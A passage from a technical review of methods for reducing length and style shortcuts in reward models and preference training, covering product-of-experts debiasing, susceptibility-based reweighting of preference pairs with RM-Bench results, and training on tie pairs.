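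Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied product of experts to this problem. For a pair of answers, the product amounts to adding the two models' score differences:

loss = −log σ(Δ*r* + Δ*b*)

Here Δ*r* is the main model's difference and Δ*b* is the bias-only model's. If people preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, a calibrated model that uses only length would give a Δ*b* of about 0.41 when the preferred answer is longer and −0.41 when it is shorter. Training then doesn't push the main model to learn that preference.

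For the bias-only model, Shen and colleagues used a model with 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model, and added random noise to its token embeddings. The noise obscures what the words mean but leaves the number of words intact, so the model can pick up length without being given it directly. They trained the two models together and used only the main one to score answers during reinforcement learning. On 4,000 generated answers, the main model's scores were spread more evenly across lengths than those of an ordinary reward model.

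This is only correlational evidence that the model depends less on length, because the longer answers may also have differed in quality. Shen and colleagues did not isolate the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, or probe the main model for length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that remedies like this one usually address a single bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that optimization pressure then shifts to other biases, much as BERT's predictions shifted to the hidden shortcut in the planted experiments.

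### Reweighting pairs by their susceptibility

Wang and colleagues start from the behavior they want to change and work back to the training pairs. They use RM-Bench, which contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer is in Hard comparisons, and the styles match in Normal comparisons. Because Easy and Hard comparisons use the same underlying answers, the gap in accuracy between them measures reliance on style much more directly than HANS measures reliance on overlap.

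A susceptibility estimates how the loss on one of these splits would respond if a particular training pair counted for more. Wang and colleagues take a trained reward model and sample many nearby settings of its weights that still fit the training data. For each training pair *j* and each split *i*, they compute

χ*ᵢⱼ* = −Cov(loss on split *i*, loss on pair *j* − average training loss)

If the settings that fit pair *j* unusually well also have a low Hard loss, the covariance is positive, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. They then choose a target, such as a higher Easy loss and a lower Hard loss, and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should achieve it:

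weight of pair *j* = 1 + α · (χ⁺ · target)*ⱼ*

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities, and α sets the strength of the change. With their main target, 5.3% of the weights were negative. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, so they trained the reward model on the opposite of what people had chosen.

They used 74,508 preference pairs to compute the weights for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They then retrained the model from the start. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining, averaged over five runs.

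| RM-Bench prompts | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 29.9 → 65.9 | 60.6 → −0.4 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 29.1 → 29.4 | 43.9 → 43.8 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 21.4 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 42.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 2.2 → −7.0 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 74.9 → 89.1 | 21.4 → −36.9 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 45.2 → 17.0 |

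The overall gap shrank, but the effect varied widely by type of prompt. Reliance on style disappeared for chat, did not change for code, and reversed for safety prompts that a model should answer. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the reward model did not become better at judging answers of the same style. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 77.4% to 76.0%. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

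Wang and colleagues traced much of the reversal to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favor of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs are majority examples for the length shortcut, but they also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. The pairs' average weight was 0.27, and more than a quarter of the weights were negative. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop in Easy accuracy on prompts that a model should answer shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons stayed the same.

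This experiment isolates a group of majority examples and shows that the model learned something useful from them besides the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar could only infer this for MNLI. Wang and colleagues did not run the corresponding test on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so the role of minority examples remains unknown.

The weights did more than penalize length. Their correlation with the length difference between preferred and rejected answers was only −0.23. Reweighting by length alone pushed Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by much more. A finer target, which treats the five kinds of prompt separately, removed the reversal on safety prompts, but it left a larger overall gap of 29.4 points and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

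Retraining other models with the same example weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Which examples encourage a shortcut may therefore depend partly on the model. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The method samples the model's parameters but does not test whether the retrained model still encodes length.

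### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, leave the existing pairs and the DPO loss unchanged and add new pairs. In each added pair, the two answers are equally good but differ in the shortcut feature, and a coin flip decides which one counts as preferred. If the model scores one answer higher by *m*, its average loss on such a tie is

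½ · [−log σ(*m*) − log σ(−*m*)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when *m* = 0, and rises to 0.81 when *m* = 1. The model can do well on ties only by ignoring the feature that distinguishes the answers. Half the ties are majority examples and half are minority examples, so the ties make the shortcut less predictive without changing how well quality predicts preference.

Moya and colleagues analyze a linear model whose features divide into those that reflect quality and those that do not. They find two ways in which it can learn a shortcut. Preferred answers may have more of the shortcut feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with quality, so that some of the weight meant for quality goes to the shortcut. More data from the same source makes the model's estimates more precise but leaves this reliance in place. Adding ties multiplies the shortcut's weight by at most

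α*v* / (α*v* + (1 − α)*t*)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and *v* and *t* measure how much the shortcut feature varies in ordinary pairs and in ties. If the two are equal and 70% of the pairs are ties, the weight falls to 30% of its original value.

If people's choices depended only on quality, and the model had the right form and could measure quality perfectly, the best fit would give length no weight, however closely length was correlated with quality. For the bias to last, length has to predict people's choices better than the model's measure of quality does. This can happen, for instance, because annotators like long answers or because the model judges quality badly, though these two effects can also cancel out.

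The experiments used artificial shortcuts rather than length. In small neural networks, accuracy was higher on pairs where the shortcut agreed with quality than on pairs where it did not, and ties reduced this gap from about 0.7 to 0.45. Moya and colleagues then trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and the number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data.

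| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| DPO with ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The drop in accuracy when the correlation reverses directly measures reliance on that correlation, and it shrank from 28 points to under 6 with no loss on ordinary data. Most of the BERT methods did worse, but Moya and colleagues had a much easier problem because they knew which features were irrelevant and could vary them freely. They did not probe the language model's representations. They also added minority and majority examples together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the minority examples.

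Ties are hard to find among real answers because someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, and that judgment may itself depend on a shortcut. According to a reply in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, if the best available measure is how good an answer looks to a careful judge, ties can't take the model beyond that measure, but they can reduce its use of cruder cues.

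Two later papers try to make the method practical. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) scores factual agreement to find pairs that state the same fact in different styles. It acknowledges that balancing the style of preferred and rejected answers does not remove the reliance on style that comes from a correlation between style and facts. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties from a fixed pool by estimating how much each would reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut.
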